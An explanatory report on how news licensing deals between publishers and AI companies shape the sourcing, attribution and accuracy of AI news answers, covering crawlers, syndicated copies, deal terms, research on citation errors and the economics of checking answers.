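# How publisher licensing deals affect the sourcing and accuracy of AI news answers

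## What do AI companies buy from publishers, and how does a news story reach an answer?

Chatbots and AI search products ("assistants" in this report), such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, answer questions about current events in their own words, but they depend on journalism that other companies produce. Some AI companies pay for it under licensing deals, which give a publisher money or services in return for the use of its content. AI companies also use a lot of journalism without paying, and some publishers have asked them not to access their sites.

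The audience for AI news answers is already large. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 surveys in which 7% of news consumers worldwide, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots for news each week. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, also reach people who never chose to consult an AI. Google said in July 2025 that AI Overviews reached more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

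Paying a publisher can change an AI answer only if it changes whether the assistant finds an article, which copy it finds, what it writes, or which link it shows. The effect therefore depends largely on what the AI company gets for its money.

### Training, grounding and display

A publisher can sell an AI company the right to use its articles for training, grounding or display. In training, the company runs huge amounts of text through a language model and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting text. In grounding, the assistant fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model as material for the answer. Display means showing the user a quotation from the article, a summary of it, or its headline with a link. A contract can grant any of these rights without the others. An archive of old articles may be worth a lot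 for training but very little for grounding answers about this morning's news.

The AI companies' technical controls are divided in roughly the same way. OpenAI runs one crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) for training, called GPTBot, and another for search, called OAI-SearchBot, and a website can allow one and block the other. Google's *Search generative AI control* lets some website owners withdraw from AI features in search, but it doesn't affect training, for which Google offers a separate control. When a site withdraws from the search features, Google stops using its pages as input for the answers (grounding) and also removes its links from those features, so an owner cannot use this control to refuse grounding and keep the links.

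A trained model keeps no usable record of which article a fact came from. Each article shifts a vast number of parameters by tiny amounts, and these shifts combine with those from every other text, including other articles that report the same facts. Finding where in the training data a model learned a given fact remains an open research question, according to *NanoKnow* (2026), a benchmark for separating what a model learned in training from what it takes from supplied documents. A model without search will still produce a citation on request, but it generates the citation the same way as the rest of its text. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that models can answer correctly and still invent the source. The paper's remedy is to attach an identifier to every document during further training and then teach the model to reproduce those identifiers as citations. Most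 citation systems take the simpler route of retrieving documents when the question comes in.

Grounding makes a link possible because the software has just fetched the page and still has its address. The link can show that the page was available and supports the claim, but not that the claim came from the page. *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a study of how models report the origin of their own answers, distinguishes between whether a document supports an answer and whether the model used it. For example, a model that answers "Paris" when given a page about France may have taken the answer from the page or learned it in training.

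If a publisher sells only training rights, nobody can later credit it for the use of its work or count that use, and the sale is hard to undo. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has ordered Google to let publishers refuse to have their content used for training. But even this order does not require Google to remove material that its models have already absorbed, according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*.

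### Attribution, provenance and faithfulness

Suppose the *Millbrook Courier*, an invented local newspaper, obtains laboratory results showing lead above the legal limit in the drinking water of 14 of the county's 60 schools. It reports the results and that the county had known since March. An hour later, Yahoo News republishes the article under an agreement with the paper, which makes Yahoo's version a syndicated copy. That evening, a parent asks an AI assistant whether the water is safe.

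In one possible answer, the assistant reports that tests found too much lead at 14 of the 60 schools, credits Yahoo News and links to Yahoo's page. Attribution means naming and linking the source of a claim in the answer, and here it is correct because the assistant used Yahoo's page. The answer is also faithful, meaning that it matches the article it cites. But it gets the provenance wrong. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from, including who published it first, and the parent can't tell from this answer that the story came from the *Courier*.

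Suppose instead that the assistant names the *Courier*, links to the original article, and tells the parent that the county has closed 14 schools. The answer credits the right source but is unfaithful, because the article reported no closures. This is arguably worse for the *Courier*, because its name now appears next to the assistant's mistake. A faithful answer can still be false. If the reporter had misread the laboratory's table, for example, a faithful answer would repeat the error.

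Regulators treat these properties differently. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, the June 2026 order that binds Google in the UK, requires "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI search features. For factuality, it requires only that Google publish an explanation of how it ensures and measures it. The duty to attribute concerns the content that Google collected from a given site, and the order does not require Google to work out who published a story first, so an accurate link to Yahoo's copy would seem to satisfy the duty.

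### From the newsroom to the answer

The *Courier*'s article can enter an assistant's system through a crawler or a direct feed. With a feed, the publisher sends the text and can include the byline, the time of publication and later corrections. A crawler copies what is on the page when it visits, and may miss a correction made an hour later. Before fetching a page, it is supposed to check robots.txt, a file that sets out which of a website's pages crawlers may fetch. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, the major AI companies all publish names for their crawlers so that site owners can write a separate rule for each. The file can't block a crawler that ignores it. OpenAI also warns that robots.txt rules may not apply when ChatGPT visits a page at a user's request.

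A publisher's reporting can still reach AI answers through other sites after the publisher blocks the crawler. If the *Courier* refuses access and Yahoo does not, the assistant gets the facts from Yahoo and credits Yahoo. Google tells site owners who withdraw from its AI features that content from other sites will remain there and may resemble theirs. Using a substitute source can also make answers less accurate. In February 2026 Suzgun and colleagues asked six assistants questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. On questions from the BBC's Hindi service, the assistants cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet, and the English-language pages they relied on gave different details from the Hindi originals. Accuracy on those questions was 79%, compared with 89 to 91% for the other regions.

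Once the system has the page, it adds the text, title, date and web address to an index, a store it can search quickly. Google's AI features show only pages that Google has indexed and that qualify to appear in ordinary search with a snippet. The index can hold both an original story and its copies, which are common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. The paper treats this as a lower bound because its sample left out many of the matching articles. In 150 matched pairs examined more closely, the most common links were a shared news-agency story (52 pairs), common ownership (40) and syndication (22).

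Software that compares wording can group such copies, but this doesn't show which outlet did the reporting, and the software fails when the copies have been reworded. The detector that Metales and colleagues used matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that language models had reworded. Publication time is also weak evidence of which outlet did the reporting. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), which proposes a market in publishers' content, cites economists' findings that copies of online news appear almost at once.

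The parent's question now triggers a search. The model usually writes several queries of its own instead of using the parent's exact words, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For *What Drives AI Citations*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet service to the small model behind the ChatGPT answers they had collected, and recorded its searches. The model wrote about four queries per question and wrote new ones each time, so two runs on the same day shared under 3% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages. Two parents who ask the same question could easily see different newspapers credited.

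A search can also bring back the wrong story, such as last year's lead tests in the next county. Most factual errors seem to begin at this step. Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of all errors to retrieval, meaning that the assistant had found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When the assistants had a correct source, they nearly always picked the right answer, but the questions gave them five options to choose from. When they had to answer one day's questions without options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17% on average.

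The assistant then selects which results the model will work with, and a page's position in the ranking matters a lot. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own ranking and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. This is partly an effect of reading order. When the two researchers shuffled the same eight sources, the model cited a source in 60% of answers if it came first and in 43% if it came last. These were commercial questions, and the percentages may differ for news, but a *Courier* article ranked fifteenth, behind its own copies, is unlikely to be cited. The answer can also be less accurate if the selected passage includes the number of schools but leaves out the sentence about new filters four paragraphs later.

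When the model writes the answer, it may treat several copies of one report as independent sources. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of them after one report and 71% after three identical reprints under different outlets' names. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% after three reprints, but none when a note identified them as copies of a single wire story. The note had no effect on Llama 3.2. Information about where a story came from can therefore protect accuracy as well as attribution, at least in a model able to use it.

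The model may also add things, or bend them. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 AI Overviews from spring 2026 into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the cited pages:

| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Cited pages support the claim | 89.0% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |

One Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the coverage it cited described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The true rate of unsupported claims could be closer to 5.3% than 11.0%, because the researchers could not check the social media posts that some Overviews cited. They also searched only for trending topics, about half of which were sport. The most relevant finding for licensing is that the credibility of the sources had little to do with how faithfully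 the Overviews reported them. Buying better journalism may therefore improve what goes into the model without making the summary more accurate.

The links in an AI answer are not always chosen before the text is written. Google explains in *AI features and your website* that its models look for more supporting pages while they generate the response, so a link may lead to a page that agrees with a sentence but played no part in producing it. By contrast, Chen and Koudas found that all 22,315 pages ChatGPT cited had come up in its own retrieval. But when ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, no cited page supported the mention in 46% of cases. This finding concerns brands rather than news events, but the mechanism is general, and a reader who sees three links under a paragraph cannot tell which sentences they support.

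### Deals, bargaining codes and opt-outs

Publishers and governments have tried to influence this path in several ways, of which private deals are the most direct. A publisher and an AI company negotiate a contract that covers training, grounding, display or a mix of these. The AI company pays either a flat fee or a usage-based one, which rises with how often the assistant fetches, uses or cites the content. A deal could plausibly improve answers by giving the assistant access to paywalled articles, supplying a clean feed, or requiring the company to link. But the contract binds only the parties to it, so if Yahoo had one and the *Courier* did not, money and links might go to Yahoo's copy.

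A bargaining code is a law that pushes platforms to negotiate payment with news publishers, often with arbitration or a charge if talks fail. Without that consequence, a platform would have little reason to offer a small publisher anything. The code directly affects how much platforms pay and which publishers they pay. It can affect AI answers only indirectly, through the agreements the parties reach or a platform's decision to avoid news.

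Under an opt-out, an AI company may use content unless the publisher objects, usually with a line in robots.txt. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a count by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found that 41.3% of the sites IPTC crawled block the crawler of Common Crawl, whose web archive AI developers use for training. About 38% block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, is drafting a common way to state preferences about AI use. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it would support a shared signal against training, but Search Engine World noted three days later that the signal was not yet active.

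The opt-out has legal force in the UK. Since 3 December 2026, the CMA's order has required Google to let publishers withhold their content from both training and grounding, and has forbidden it to rank them lower in ordinary search results for doing so. Publishers get control over single pages in March 2027. Google may still negotiate with publishers over how they use these controls, and being able to refuse credibly gives a publisher something to sell.

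## What do the contracts promise about links, credit and accuracy?

The licensing contracts between the big AI companies and news publishers are confidential, as Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) points out. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from press releases and reporters with sources inside the companies. Companies write press releases to make a deal look good, so they may well announce that an assistant will link to a publisher without saying what happens if it doesn't.

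The table below compares ten deals. The terms of OpenAI's early agreements come from the companies' announcements, many of which appear in *Journalism Zero*, an interview study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism that covers deals up to May 2025. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) describes Amazon's deal with the Times, and *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) covers Meta's licensing. The terms of Anthropic's first news deal come from *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), which relays a report in the trade magazine Adweek. A dash marks a term that these accounts don't specify.

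| Deal | Uses covered | Links or credit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press (AP) and OpenAI, July 2023 | Text archive since 1985, for training and grounding, for two years | — | — |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI, December 2023 | Archive for training; new articles in answers | Attribution and links to full articles | One-off fee, recurring income, extra for popular content |
| Financial Times and OpenAI, April 2024 | Current journalism in ChatGPT | Attributed summaries and quotes, with links | — |
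| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | Display of articles in answers | — | About $250 million over five years |
| Guardian and OpenAI, February 2025 | Short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT | Attribution | — |
| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | Summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa; training | Links to Times products | $20–25 million a year |
| News Corp and Meta, March 2026 | Meta's AI products | — | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
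| AP and OpenAI, May 2026 | US vote counts until the 2028 general election | — | — |
| AP and Anthropic, November 2026 | Live data on election night | Credit to AP | — |
| Condé Nast and Meta, November 2026 | — | — | — |

The prices for the Times and News Corp come from reporting by the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, not from the contracts.

### From archives to live answers

OpenAI's first deal with a news organisation, the 2023 agreement with AP, mainly covered old articles, but AP kept adding recent stories to the archive, so OpenAI could also use it for grounding. Five months later, Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Bild, sold OpenAI the right to train on its archive and to use its new articles in ChatGPT's answers. Many of OpenAI's later deals are similar. According to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, the publisher typically provides its archive and two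 or more years of new articles, and OpenAI pays with a mix of cash, credits and access to its technology.

An AI company's right to train on a publisher's articles can expire. Nick Thompson of The Atlantic said that OpenAI could train models on the magazine's articles for only two years and would then destroy its copy, so later models would not learn from them without a new deal.

AI companies now seem to put less weight on training and more on grounding. Rob Kelly, a podcast host who once ran a business licensing magazine articles, keeps a spreadsheet of 99 AI licensing deals, which he discussed in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). By his count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while today roughly 40 to 50% emphasise it. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the real fall is probably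 smaller than these figures suggest. Kelly doesn't think training is finished. Amazon bought both training and grounding rights from the Times in 2025, and Google was reportedly seeking broader rights from publishers in June 2026, including the right to train, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). Anthropic's deal with AP is the clearest example of a grounding deal, since data for live answers is the only thing AP has been reported to sell.

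Kelly's count of 99 deals includes some outside news, such as the business review site Yelp's contract with OpenAI, which puts a "request a quote" button into ChatGPT's answers about plumbers. The count also goes back to a $100 million arrangement between the New York Times and Google. Counting only news publishers would give a lower number, and adding film studios, record labels and photo libraries would give a much higher one.

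Even among news deals, the total depends on what counts as one deal. Dow Jones announced in 2024 that it had AI licensing agreements with nearly 4,000 sources for a single research product, Factiva Smart Summary, which could be counted as one deal or as thousands. Tobitt (2026) notes in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that Google presents the AI agreements it announced in December 2025 as extensions of existing partnerships and does not call them licences. A strict count would therefore leave them out.

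Some deals are never announced in a press release. Davies learned of Meta's contract with Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and the New Yorker, from two people familiar with it. Roger Lynch, Condé Nast's outgoing chief executive, had mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. Any total for licensing deals is therefore likely to be too low.

Counts of OpenAI's news deals agree more closely. The Tow Center counted 17 by May 2025, and Tobitt counted around 20 in October 2026. If both are right, OpenAI signed most of its news partners in under two years and has added only a few since. One AI leader at a news organisation told the Tow Center that the market was probably at its "high-water mark" and that publishers without a deal within a year were unlikely to get one. That looks about right for OpenAI but wrong for the market as a whole, where Meta and Amazon have become more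 active buyers.

The slowdown fits many publishers' suspicion, voiced in the same interviews, that AI companies were paying mainly to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI had two news deals when the New York Times sued it in December 2023, and it made 15 more in the following 16 months. One former platform executive called the deals "no-sue deals". In 2026 the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement.

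A company that licenses news to settle or avoid lawsuits has little reason to negotiate hard over how its product will treat the articles, and that affects the accuracy of its answers. But lawsuits can't be the whole explanation for these deals. Ehsan reports that no publisher had sued Anthropic when it signed with AP, and Anthropic seems to have needed the data. It had maintained that fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, covered its use of news. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026) reports that publishers responded by blocking Anthropic's crawlers, and that the lack of recent articles made it hard for Claude to answer questions about current events.

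### A link, a credit or only permission

Several publishers announced links. Axel Springer and OpenAI said that ChatGPT would summarise Axel Springer's articles, including some that readers normally pay for, with attribution and links to the full text. The Financial Times announced attributed summaries, quotes and links. News Corp used looser wording, announcing that OpenAI "has permission to display content from News Corp mastheads", which on its own does not oblige OpenAI to do anything. The Atlantic said that its articles would be "discoverable" in ChatGPT and that it would help to shape how OpenAI presents news in future products. This role lets the magazine give its views but does not guarantee any particular result.

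It is also unclear how much a promised link adds, because OpenAI offers links to all publishers. When it announced its search prototype in July 2024, it said that the product would prominently cite and link to publishers and that responses would have "clear, in-line, named attribution and links". That statement applied to the *Millbrook Courier* as much as to the Financial Times. A partner's promised credit may therefore look much like what other publishers get without a contract. A contract might still be worth something, since a publisher can enforce it, while OpenAI can change its product whenever it likes.

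Prominence would be the more valuable extra. In 2024 Adweek obtained a pitch deck for OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program. Partners would receive priority placement in conversations, more prominent links and "richer brand expression", according to *Leaked OpenAI slide deck reveals how it's wooing publishers*, a Verge item copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev. OpenAI would also pay them a guaranteed sum and a variable one. In return it would get training data and a licence to display their content with attribution and links. OpenAI disputed Adweek's account. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that OpenAI was in effect deciding which outlets were "high quality" by criteria that outsiders could not see.

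No publisher has confirmed that its contract includes priority placement. The pitch deck was only an opening offer, and OpenAI showed it to publishers before launching ChatGPT search. If the signed contracts do include priority placement, it could change answers a great deal, because the top few results get most of the citations. A later section covers measurements of whether partners appear more often.

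OpenAI has been fairly open that it doesn't promise links will bring publishers readers. Press Gazette reported that Varun Shetty, who handles OpenAI's relations with publishers, told a group of them that traffic was not the "core value" of appearing in ChatGPT search. Partners had told OpenAI that the readers it did send were good ones. OpenAI's answer on sharing revenue from the adverts that ChatGPT was testing was "Not at this point."

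The announced promises also cover attribution only for the article an assistant summarises. Under them, OpenAI must credit Axel Springer when ChatGPT summarises one of its articles. No publisher has announced a term that would make an assistant use the original article instead of a copy on Yahoo News, or name the newspaper that broke a story when the assistant relies on another outlet's report. For a publisher whose work other outlets rewrite within the hour, such a term could be worth more than the link.

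### Flat fees, bonuses and ceilings

Payment terms vary more than the announcements suggest. Axel Springer got a fee for its archive, recurring income for new articles, and what the Financial Times called "kickers", extra payments that rise as OpenAI uses more of its articles. People Inc., the American magazine group, has what its innovation chief Jon Roberts described as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal" with Meta, so Meta presumably pays the same however often its assistant uses the group's articles. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, signed a usage-based contract with Amazon in 2026.

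These prices are hard to compare. News Corp's contract with OpenAI works out at about $50 million a year. Its contract with Meta is worth "up to" $50 million a year, which implies a condition that the public does not know. The condition could be usage, the number of titles, or something unrelated to the quality of answers. Company accounts are of limited help. People Inc. told investors that Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to its $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in one quarter of 2026, which leaves Meta's share unknown. Kelly thinks the most important point is that publishers spend almost nothing to earn this money. Because of that, $50 million a year matters even to News Corp, and a publisher has good reason to sign without insisting on much else.

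### What publishers know about accuracy clauses

The best public evidence on accuracy comes from Mark Howard, chief operating officer of Time, which has deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity. In early 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked him whether the AI companies had committed to surfacing partners' content accurately in their search products. He confirmed that this was the intention but said the companies did not commit to being 100 percent accurate, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

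No AI company could honestly promise perfection, and Howard's answer leaves open whether Time's contracts set a lower standard, such as a maximum error rate or a deadline for fixing mistakes, or merely state a shared aim. The question was also about surfacing, which means finding the right article and pointing to it. An assistant could do that every time and still get the story wrong in its summary. Howard seemed relaxed about errors. He said "shame on them" of any consumer who believed that a free product would be fully accurate, and he expected the products to keep improving.

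OpenAI told CJR that it had "collaborated with partners to improve in-line citation accuracy", which also sets no standard that a publisher could hold it to. None of the deals in the table comes with an announced procedure for errors. If ChatGPT attributes a false claim to the Financial Times, the public doesn't know whether the newspaper can demand a correction, how quickly OpenAI would have to act, or whether OpenAI would owe compensation. The public also doesn't know whether any contract requires the AI company to stop using the old version of an article once the publisher has corrected it.

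The election deals are a partial exception, because vote counts are among the easiest news to check. In the Associated Press' *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026), the agency's head of elections called its data "factual, accurate and nonpartisan", but he was describing what AP sends to OpenAI, not what ChatGPT does with it. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promises live AP vote counts for the United States and Brazil once polls close, and adds that election officials remain the authority on certified results. For questions about how and where to vote, ChatGPT uses a different supplier, the nonprofit Democracy Works. OpenAI does commit to links for these answers, saying that they link to official election sources so that people can check the details.

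The terms of Anthropic's election deal with AP are less clear, because neither company has discussed it on the record. Adweek relied on two people familiar with the agreement. Ehsan, relaying that report, describes the data as election-night polling and notes that Adweek did not mention race calls, results or AP's archive. IT之家, working from the same report, describes live election results. Anthropic had announced in October that Claude would show official voting information and live results, but The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) names Democracy Works as the partner, not AP. Ehsan and IT之家 agree that Claude would credit AP and that the price and duration are undisclosed.

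### Who sees the usage data?

A publisher can see crawler visits and click-throughs on its own website, but not the answers that drew on an article without linking to it. Publishers told the Tow Center they wanted to know how often an assistant cited them, on which topics, how often people clicked, and how often it consulted an article and then cited someone else. Without data on that last point, a publisher would struggle to show that the assistant had used its reporting but credited a rival's.

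Perplexity's programme for publishers includes analytics on trends and content performance. An executive at a global outlet with several AI deals said the outlet's AI partners seemed open to providing fairly detailed data, but the executive had never received satisfactory data from any technology company and didn't expect to now. As of 2024, Google gave publishers no figures on AI Overviews, according to an editor at the Washington Post.

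Howard's more recent remarks suggest that a licence has not solved this for Time. In The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), he said that some Time articles receive more referrals from AI products than citations in them, which should be impossible. He concluded that the models must be storing what they collect and using it later. That could be right, but an incomplete count of citations would produce the same pattern, and nobody outside the AI companies can count every citation. Either way, although Time has two AI deals, Howard appears to be inferring from indirect signs how its partners' systems use its articles.

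Secrecy about terms makes this worse. Brookings describes publishers as "negotiating blind" because they don't know how often AI companies use their work or what it earns. They also don't know what their competitors agreed to. Publishers' staff may not know the terms of their own employer's deal. When The Atlantic signed with OpenAI in 2024, its journalists' union demanded that management publish the terms "immediately".

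Because of this secrecy, the lack of any known accuracy clause does not show that the contracts have none. A publisher might have negotiated a right to corrections without disclosing it, perhaps because the contract forbids disclosure. An outsider who catches ChatGPT misquoting a partner can't tell whether OpenAI has breached its contract. And if a partner turns up unusually often in answers, the reason might be its contract, its fame, its open website or the quality of its reporting.

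### SPUR and the attempt at common terms

One of the Tow Center's interviewees suggested that publishers agree on minimum demands for data and use them as leverage in negotiations. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News are now attempting something similar. In February 2026 they launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR, which wants common standards for AI licensing deals and fair payment terms. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, an executive at the New York Times, said the standards should not be "unilaterally set by tech platforms".

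SPUR has grown quickly. The Associated Press, the Belgian-Dutch group Mediahuis and the French publisher CMA Media (unrelated to the British regulator) have joined as founding members. In October 2026, Tobitt reported more than 40 further members, including the New York Times, The Atlantic, The Economist and ITV News. Press Gazette, for which Tobitt writes, has joined as an associate.

Among SPUR's members, The Guardian, the Financial Times, AP and The Atlantic license content to OpenAI, while the Times is suing OpenAI and licenses content to Amazon. This gives SPUR a lot of experience of what AI companies will accept. But members with confidential contracts might not be free to share their terms with the others, and a publisher that already has good terms gains less from a common standard than one with none.

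The publishers with the most to gain may be the least able to negotiate. An interviewee from a licensed outlet gave the Tow Center the example of a newspaper in Paducah, Kentucky, the only one covering four counties. An AI assistant would depend on its reporting to answer questions about that area, but the paper was unlikely to be paid because its editors "don't have Sam Altman's email address". Standard terms on credit, corrections and usage data would give such a paper something to ask for, but it would still need a buyer, or one of the marketplaces and collective licences described in a later section.

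As of October 2026, SPUR's members were still trying to agree on their standards. Any standard they agree on will bind an AI company only if that company accepts it in a contract.

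## When does an AI company gain by getting the news right?

No publisher has announced a contract that makes an AI company pay for misreporting the publisher's articles. A deal without such a term could still improve answers by giving the assistant better material. It could also give the AI company more reason to check the assistant's answers, but only if mistakes hurt the company more than they did before the deal.

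### Better access to the article

Suppose the *Millbrook Courier* corrects the number of schools in a story from 14 to 12. A feed provided under a licensing deal can deliver the correction within minutes, while an assistant that relies on a crawler may keep giving the number as 14 until the crawler's next visit. A deal can also keep links working, because the publisher can report every changed URL, and it can provide the full text of paywalled articles when a search engine would show only a few lines.

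Sometimes those few lines are all the assistant gets. In the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's browsing function sends a query to Microsoft's Bing, receives links and short extracts, and then opens only the pages that look relevant. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI told the court that more than 96% of the copies the publishers attribute to this function were extracts alone. OpenAI has a legal interest in that figure, and many of the extracts probably came from pages that ChatGPT was right to ignore. But an answer written from an extract can miss information further down the article, which the full text would supply.

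Better access should mainly reduce retrieval errors, which made up more than 70% of all errors in the tests by Suzgun and colleagues. If an assistant got 20% of its news answers wrong, 70% of those errors came from retrieval, and a deal prevented half of the retrieval errors, its error rate would fall to 13%. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, since a contract with one publisher does not stop a search from returning another site's outdated page. Access also does little about errors that the model introduces while writing.

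### What a check is worth

An AI company could catch many of the remaining errors by checking each answer before the user sees it, for example by having a second model compare every claim with the cited page. This takes computing power and makes the user wait. Let c be the cost of checking one answer, q the chance that the answer contains an error, d the chance that someone notices the error, and L what the company then loses, perhaps through a cancelled subscription or bad publicity. If the check catches every error, it pays for itself when

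c < q × d × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss from an unchecked answer. If, for illustration, q is 0.2, d is 0.01 and L is $0.50, the expected loss is $0.001. A check that costs $0.002 would cost twice as much as it saves, so a company that cared only about profit would leave the errors in.

Now suppose the contract makes the company pay the publisher $1 for every error that comes to light. L rises to $1.50 and the expected loss to $0.003, so the $0.002 check is worth making. A smaller penalty would also work, as long as it raised L above $1.

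A flat fee has no such effect. If the company earns R from its answers and pays the publisher a fee F, it keeps R − F − c when it checks and R − F − qdL when it doesn't. F appears in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison. News Corp's roughly $50 million a year from OpenAI would not tip this decision, and neither would $500 million, because OpenAI owes the money whether its answers are right or wrong. (The next section deals with payments that depend on use.)

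The same arithmetic shows what else could change the decision:

| Situation | q | d | L | Expected loss | Does a $0.002 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.20 | 0.01 | $0.50 | $0.00100 | No |
| $1 penalty | 0.20 | 0.01 | $1.50 | $0.00300 | Yes |
| People notice three times as many errors | 0.20 | 0.03 | $0.50 | $0.00300 | Yes |
| $1 penalty and better access | 0.13 | 0.01 | $1.50 | $0.00195 | No |

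Tripling the share of errors that people notice has as much effect as the $1 penalty, and it doesn't require a publisher to win a difficult negotiation. Checking would also pay at the starting values, without any contract, if a check cost less than $0.001.

The bottom row shows a problem for anyone designing a deal that combines the penalty with better access. Better access lowers the error rate from 20% to 13%, but it also makes each check less likely to find an error, just enough to make checking unprofitable. Errors therefore remain in 13% of answers, whereas with the penalty alone the company would have checked its answers and removed every error. Real checks miss some errors, and with the penalty alone, a $0.002 check is worth making only if it catches more than two-thirds of them. Still, a publisher that offers a clean feed may be disappointed if it assumes the AI company will be as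 careful as before.

A penalty can also push an assistant towards the wrong source. Suppose the *Courier* has a contract with a $1 penalty and Yahoo has none. Answering from the *Courier*'s page costs the AI company $0.002 for the check, while answering from Yahoo's copy, unchecked, carries an expected loss of $0.001, so the company saves money by using the copy. To prevent this, the *Courier*'s contract would also have to require the assistant to prefer the original.

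### When a contract comes up for renewal

The fee dropped out because the calculation covered a single answer. Most deals last for years, and a publisher that keeps finding mistakes under its name can refuse to renew, which adds to L. If renewal would bring the AI company $10 million in profit, and each error the publisher notices reduces the chance of renewal by one in ten million, each such error costs the company an extra $1 in expected profit, the same as the penalty.

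At the starting values, an assistant that gave 100 million answers a year from the publisher's articles would produce 200,000 noticed errors. To meet the condition, those errors together would have to reduce the chance of renewal by only two percentage points. But the publisher has to be the one who notices them, and publishers see very little of what assistants write. The AI company also has to care now about a negotiation that may be years away, which is a long time in this industry. News Corp's contract with OpenAI, for example, runs for five years.

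A bigger flat fee could even weaken the publisher's threat to leave over misquotations, because the AI company would have less profit to lose and the publisher would have more income to give up. The threat is more believable from a publisher that has another buyer for the same articles, or from one whose reporting the AI company can't easily replace.

### Do users notice, and do they care?

An AI company's reputation with its users should matter more than its reputation with any one publisher. If users abandoned assistants that cited poor sources or got stories wrong, L would be high even without a contract. The evidence suggests that users mostly stay, at least while nobody tells them about the errors.

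In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) used data from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. The site collected about 24,000 conversations between March and May 2025, involving models from OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. Yang selected 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, then estimated which features made an answer more likely to win. Neither the quality of the cited news outlets nor their political leaning had a statistically significant effect. Longer answers tended to win, which gives AI companies a reason to add sentences, and each added sentence could contain an error.

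This doesn't prove that users are indifferent to bad sources, because they rarely had one to reject. Depending on the provider, about 90 to 96% of the news citations that Yang could rate went to high-quality outlets. The ratings also apply to outlets, not answers, so an answer that misquoted Reuters would count as well sourced. Still, these data give an AI company little reason to pay for better news sources, and none to pay for checks that users can't see.

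An experiment provides stronger evidence about links. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of American adults, search results on nine subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw text from Google's AI Overviews without references, and others saw it with clickable reference links. The researchers randomly varied whether those links were valid or were broken or invented. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, but valid links did so no more than invalid ones.

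So a company that adds links gains trust whether or not it checks that they support the answer. But when the nine topics were analyzed separately, trust rose significantly for only three: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police, and policy against inflation. People may also behave differently when they look something up for their own purposes. Li and Aral note that only the search companies can run such experiments on real users, and that the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

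In another part of the experiment, the researchers coloured the passages in which the AI had low confidence. People then trusted the answer less and were less willing to share it, even when the display also marked the high-confidence passages. A company that discloses its assistant's uncertainty may therefore lose trust to one that doesn't. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy and its founding sponsor, the consultancy Accenture, funded the research.

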